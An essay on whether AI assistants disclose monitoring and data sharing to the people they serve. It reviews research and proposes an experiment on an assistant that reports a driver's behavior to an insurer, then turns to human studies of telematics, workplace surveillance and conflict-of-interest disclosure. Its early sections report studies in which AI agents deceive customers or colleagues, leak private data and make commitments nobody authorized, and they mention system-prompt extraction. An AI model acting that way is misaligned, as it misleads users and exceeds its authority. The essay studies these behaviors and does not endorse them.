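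Language models can leak information even when instructed to keep it secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) studies how an instruction to keep a single word secret affects a model's writing, and calls the result involuntary leakage. It also notes earlier work showing that outsiders can extract system prompts from deployed models. A vendor that describes its insurance program in the system prompt and marks it confidential therefore risks having a researcher or journalist find it. An ordinary driver is much less likely to try to extract the prompt, so she gains little unless someone publishes it.

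A model may also deceive without being told to. *Trilemma* (2026) tested nine models as personal agents for people working on a shared task with colleagues. Each agent had to balance its user's interests, confidentiality and honesty toward the colleagues. All nine models did things nobody had asked for, including deceiving people, disclosing private information and making commitments the user had not authorized. The paper does not claim that its rates apply in other settings. A car assistant with a confidential insurance program faces a similar conflict between confidentiality and honesty, except that the *Trilemma* agents worked for the user and might deceive other people on the user's behalf.

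### Company agents that know what a customer is owed

The experiment closest to the driver's question is about customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model working for a company deals with a customer who is owed something the company would rather not provide.

A false answer in such a test could be an honest mistake, so the researchers first ask the model a neutral question to confirm that it knows what the customer is owed. They then give the model a reason to deny it and let it talk with a simulated customer over several rounds. The test covers 112 cases in eight areas of customer service, and distinguishes lies that arise from the incentive alone from lies that the company explicitly orders. Across 18 models, the amount of deception without such orders varied substantially by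 model family and by area.

That distinction matters to the driver because OpenAI's rules treat lying because of an incentive differently from lying on orders. Better training could help if a model lies because of the incentive alone, but if it lies only when ordered to, the vendor or the rules would have to change.

Being owed a refund is still different from having your data sent to an insurer. A customer who asks for a refund usually suspects that one is due and may push back when the agent refuses. The woman in the car may have no idea that an insurer is involved, so she is more likely to accept the first answer. The company's potential loss also differs, because it pays for a refund once, while a driver who learns about the insurer could leave the program for good.

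### Personal data sent to the wrong people

Other experiments test whether agents share personal data in violation of a setting's norms, usually with Nissenbaum's contextual integrity as the standard. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) traces how these tests developed. Early ones, such as ConfAIde, had models read short stories and judge whether sharing the information would be appropriate. Others drew their norms from laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR. More recent tests give an agent a task and record what it does, and one of them, Privacy in Action, examines the gap between a model's judgments and its behavior. If that gap is wide, a car assistant's judgment about whether it would be right to tell an insurer about a night trip is weak evidence of whether it would send the record.

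*CI-Work* (2026) comes closest to the employee's situation because it is set inside a company. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the agent looks up information for a task and has to pass on the entries the recipient needs while withholding sensitive entries the recipient should not get. An office assistant would face the same choice if a manager asked for a summary of the week's work and the files included the employee's draft complaint.

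*PrivacyFlow* also describes two tests of agents that use websites. AgentDAM supplies sensitive data with the task and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. By that measure, sending braking data to a repair workshop would count as a leak, just as sending it to an insurer would. SPILLage ran agents on live shopping sites and found that they overshared five times as often through clicks and navigation as through written text. An evaluator who read only a car assistant's messages to the driver could therefore miss most of what it disclosed.

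*Capable but Careless* (2026) tests computer-use agents in invented workspaces. It notes that its leak rates are not estimates of real-world harm, because its scenarios are deliberately difficult, and that its labels for proper and improper sharing are judgments that could differ between cultures and organizations. The second caveat is a serious limit for the leased car, where the driver and the insurer disagree about that label. Someone has to decide whether the insurer should get the data before a benchmark can show whether an agent follows that norm.

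These tests mostly look for information that an agent reveals by accident while doing another task. The vendor intends the insurance report to be sent, so an agent that sends it correctly might count as leaking or as doing its job, depending on who wrote the test's labels.

*Tracking Conversations* (2026) tests products instead of models. It compares the data that 20 chatbots send to other companies with their privacy policies. Eight policies described types of recipients or purposes but did not name the companies that the researchers saw receiving data. The policies for Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that was receiving the text of conversations. A chatbot relying on one of these three policies to answer a question would repeat the omission without intending to mislead the user.

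### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests how a model answers when it has a duty to report on its user and the user asks about that duty. A search found no experiment that does, though one may exist.

Researchers could build this experiment largely from existing methods. The system prompt would describe the insurance program, and, as in KnownLieBench, a neutral question would first confirm that the model knows who receives the data. One version of the prompt would add nothing more. Others would add that drivers who learn of the program tend to leave it, that the program is confidential, or that the model must deny it exists. In some trials the driver would ask, "Does anyone else see how I drive?", and in others she would only ask for directions, to test whether the model mentions the data sharing unprompted.

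Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the data would go to a repair workshop, to show whether the model hides all recipients or only those that could cost the driver money. In the other, the car would send no reports, to test whether the model's refusals reveal the insurance program.

The grading would have to distinguish a full answer, a refusal, a true but misleading answer and a false denial. People should check a good share of the grades, because the judges in the sponsorship study disagreed widely about concealment.

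## Studies of how people respond to monitoring and to being told of it

An honest answer about the insurer is useful to the driver only if she can act on it. The insurer and the employer are concerned with whether monitoring still works once people know about it. The evidence on both questions comes from insurance customers, employees and paid volunteers in experiments, few of whom were talking to an AI assistant.

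### Drivers who agreed to be tracked

The best evidence on driving comes from a voluntary monitoring program. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied more than a million customers of a large American car insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. The insurer told them that it tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how it used these to set prices. Customers received an average discount of 4.6% for joining. Good driving lowered their later premiums, and bad driving could raise them.

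Simply comparing volunteers with everyone else would mislead, because careful drivers have more to gain from joining. Jin and Vasserman instead relied on the fact that the tracking was temporary. They looked at how each volunteer's claims changed after the device came out, and subtracted the change among customers who had never joined:

effect of tracking = (volunteers' claims afterward − volunteers' claims while tracked) − (other customers' later claims − their earlier claims)

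Volunteers had 0.009 fewer claims per driver per six months while tracked than afterward, a 23% reduction. The average volunteer used the device for only 142 days of the first six months, and adjusting to a full six months brings the reduction to about 30%. As a check, Jin and Vasserman repeated the comparison for later periods, when nobody was being tracked, and found no such difference.

In the first six months, volunteers had 0.014 fewer claims each than similar customers who had not joined. Changed driving accounted for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%. The other 36% came from self-selection, because safer drivers had chosen to join.

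These figures describe volunteers, and people who declined may be less able to improve their driving. They are also based on insurance claims, so they don't confirm the estimate of 30% fewer fatal accidents that Ben-Shahar cites. Because the insurer sent text messages and the device could beep at bad driving, some of the improvement may have come from these reminders rather than the prospect of a discount.

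Even so, the study weakens the safety argument for a secret report because, as Jin and Vasserman note, drivers respond to the tracking only if they know about it.

The volunteers knew about the device, and their scores still predicted claims well after it was gone. A volunteer whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the next six months. Those with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than customers who had declined, and those with the worst had 40% more. An insurer might still want secrecy for accuracy, since people who know about the device will behave better. A secret record might predict claims even better, but the study had no secretly tracked group to compare.

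The insurer loses participants by asking, and only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the program. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being tracked about as much as losing $93, a figure that includes the effort of driving carefully and the bother of deciding as well as lost privacy. They say this reluctance helped prevent the unraveling described earlier. The reluctance also gives a vendor a motive not to tell drivers about a report, because drivers who don't know about it can't demand a discount for it.

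Society would gain less if the tracking were secret. By the study's estimate, the program was worth about $13 a year per customer to drivers and the insurer combined, and 64% of that came from safer driving during the tracking. A secret program would lose that part and keep only the benefit of more accurate prices.

### Performance and stress at work

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies, give little support to the claim, often made by employers, that monitoring makes people work better. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73. Ravid's team published a larger analysis in 2022 with different effect sizes, so the figures below apply only to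 the earlier version.

Both papers report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Overall performance | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Rule-breaking and similar behavior | 0.09 | no figure |

These effects are small. If half of a large workforce were monitored and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. Neither figure for overall performance differs reliably from zero, though Ravid and colleagues found a slight gain (0.11) on a narrower measure of how well people did their assigned tasks.

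The averages also combine very different situations. In one monitoring experiment, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces, where people can lose their jobs. Half of the studies they analyzed date from 2009 or earlier, long before AI office assistants stored people's drafts.

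Ravid and colleagues conclude that organizations can expect better attitudes from workers if they monitor more transparently and less invasively. They also conclude that people find monitoring stressful whatever form it takes. The analysis behind this second conclusion compared monitoring by its purpose, target and timing, but did not classify the studies by how much the workers knew, so it does not show whether an honest explanation would reduce their stress.

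Telling people constantly may be worse than telling them once. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.27 when workers received feedback and at −0.02 when they didn't. Monitoring with feedback also had a more negative correlation with job satisfaction. The jobs may have differed in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause. Still, a vendor should be cautious about having an assistant read out a driver's score after every trip. Answering a question about who receives the score is much less intrusive.

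The purpose of monitoring may matter more than the technology. Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organization, found no apparent link between poor health and monitoring that supports workers, for example by protecting their safety. Monitoring that disciplines workers or discourages them from speaking up was much more strongly linked to poor health and poor well-being. The office assistant in the running example could serve either purpose, depending on whether the company searches its records to fix a software problem or to find out who is complaining.

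### Why monitored workers may break more rules

Monitoring can also encourage the conduct it is supposed to prevent. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and work slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor people who already break rules, so the team also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those told of the surveillance cheated more.

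Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a reduced sense of responsibility. Monitored participants more often said that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. Participants cheated less under surveillance when the administrator treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

The experiment compared people who expected surveillance with people who did not, and it had no group who discovered it later. It therefore did not test whether an employer could avoid the problem by saying nothing, although an employer might argue this because hearing about the surveillance changed people's behavior. The results on fairness suggest that a later discovery could do more damage than an open announcement, since few people would think secret surveillance respectful. That is an inference, and the article gives no effect sizes.

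Siegel and colleagues' figure of 0.09 is in the same direction, but it isn't independent confirmation because their analysis includes a 2021 paper by Thiel's team.

The volunteers in the insurance program drove better when they knew about the tracking, while Thiel's participants behaved worse. The drivers had chosen to take part and could earn a discount, whereas Thiel's participants had no say in the surveillance. The woman with the leased car is somewhere in between, because she signed the lease but may not have noticed the clause.

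### What an explanation adds

In a randomized trial reported in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) hired workers in an online labor market (434, according to UC San Diego). They varied whether the workers were under surveillance and whether the employer justified that decision by their performance so far. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but workers produced significantly less when nobody explained why the surveillance was there or why it had stopped.

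An entry in the AEA RCT Registry, which appears to describe the same trial, gives an example of an explanation an employer could offer. All the workers entered data for two hours while software sent the employer a screenshot every ten minutes. The plan was then to tell some of the more productive workers that they could spend the remaining six hours unmonitored because they had done well. They therefore all knew about the screenshots from the start. The trial measures the value of giving workers a reason, which an employer can't do if it hides the monitoring.

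Two field experiments tested the effect of making monitoring more visible. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya that made it more obvious to remote workers that someone was checking their work, without changing their pay or the technology. The workers did better on parts of the job that the employer did not directly pay for. In *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance*, a service organization gave employees daily figures on their work group that only supervisors had previously seen. Their strictly nonproductive time fell by 11% relative to a control group.

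The service organization's experiment most closely resembles an assistant that shows users the report about them, and it helped the employer. But it included colleagues' figures, so comparison or embarrassment may explain some of the effect. An assistant that told an employee only about her own records might have less influence on how she works.

### When advisers disclosed a conflict of interest

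The main evidence against relying on disclosure comes from experiments on biased advice. In the best-known one, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed how much money was in jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full figures.

In the experiment, 147 participants acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a written suggestion from an adviser. Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators in one of these groups received a note in large print disclosing this incentive.

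| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but they lowered their guesses relative to the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, which did not fully correct for the added exaggeration. Their errors were larger and their earnings lower, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

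The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16. People tended to underestimate the coins' value, so inflated advice happened to move their guesses closer to it. The disclosed group still had the largest errors because its guesses were more scattered.

Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using four Pittsburgh houses because participants could judge them better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but Cain reports effects on people's earnings similar to those in the first experiment.

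Cain proposes two reasons why disclosure makes advisers exaggerate. They may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel entitled to give biased advice once the listener has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both mechanisms.

### When disclosure helps

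Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers avoid the conflict of interest, which advisers in the earlier experiments could not do. Advisers told a partner how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and the partner earned $5 for a nearly correct estimate. In a baseline experiment where the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure again made the advice more biased. The average suggestion was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it.

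In the next experiment, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the partner was accurate and earning $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 dots too high. When the choice stayed hidden, 63% took the $10 deal, which created a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose it, 33% did. With disclosure, the share of partners who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Disclosure worked because it changed which deal advisers accepted, not because it made partners better at correcting for bias.

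In a third experiment, which added voluntary disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 23% when it was optional. But partners in the optional group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. A driver whose car assistant never mentions data sharing gets no such signal.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But clients can punish a bad adviser only after they notice the bad advice, and most of GM's customers did not know the company was selling their data.

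Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are skeptical of the more encouraging laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and the patient then has little idea how much to discount the recommendation.

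### Disclosing a data flow without giving advice

The coin-jar result does not apply well to the driver's question. An estimator who learns that her adviser has a conflict of interest has to work out how far the advice is wrong, and she lacks the information to do that. A driver who is told "Your insurer receives your braking record" has nothing to correct for and can act on the statement without judging anyone's motives. The assistant also has nothing to exaggerate, because it is naming a recipient rather than suggesting a number.

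The result does apply if she then asks which insurance policy to buy. Disclosing the vendor's interest may not protect her from slanted advice, just as "Sponsored" labels did little to protect the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Sah and Loewenstein's experiments support removing the conflict here, for example by having the assistant refer her to an independent comparison site.

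Moral licensing could still affect the people who run the vendor. Once the assistant tells every driver about the braking data, managers may feel freer to add location data, reasoning that customers know the car reports on them. None of these experiments tested a company making such a decision. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest, more hopefully, that a carmaker might sign fewer contracts if it had to tell drivers about every buyer. But most advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons, and they were individuals with a few dollars at stake. A company under pressure to raise revenue may be less likely to refuse on ethical grounds.

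People could also trust the assistant too much because it is candid. Cain suggests that a patient whose doctor admits to receiving money from a drug company may conclude that the doctor is unusually open, and rely more on the doctor's advice. Similarly, a driver who hears a frank answer about the insurer could assume she has heard about every recipient of the records, unless the assistant also mentions what it can't see.

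People also tend to ignore disclosures, as Sah and Loewenstein note from earlier research. A driver who has asked a question is at least listening, but experiments with large-print notes and handwritten statements can't establish whether drivers would understand and remember a spoken answer.

Understanding the answer may also not be enough. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based partly on interviews with workers, argues that researchers should support people who resist or refuse workplace surveillance instead of only trying to reduce its risks. A truck driver who learns that the camera scores every trip may have no alternative but to quit, whereas the employee with the complaint can write the draft at home on her own computer if the warning comes in time.

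### What drivers and workers know and want to know

*How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars* says that many drivers may not realize that data collected without their direct consent affects their premiums. The GM case, in which enrollment screens failed to mention the sales, makes this plausible, but the claim is not a measurement. The insurance study can't show how many drivers are unaware, since everyone who plugged in the device had agreed to it. A survey could ask drivers who receives their data and check their answers against what their cars send. This would show how often an honest assistant would be telling people something new.

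There is slightly more evidence about workers. Thiel and colleagues mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. But people can accept monitoring without approving of it, and a good explanation could lead them to accept monitoring they would be right to oppose.

Telling workers how their records might be used can also make them less cooperative. In an online experiment reported in *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that their employer might use surveillance data to train AI models said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring, though they may not act on these intentions. The result means that workers had been cooperating partly because they didn't know what their records might be used for. An employer could take this as a reason to say nothing, and an office assistant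 that hid the possible use would be helping to keep workers uninformed.
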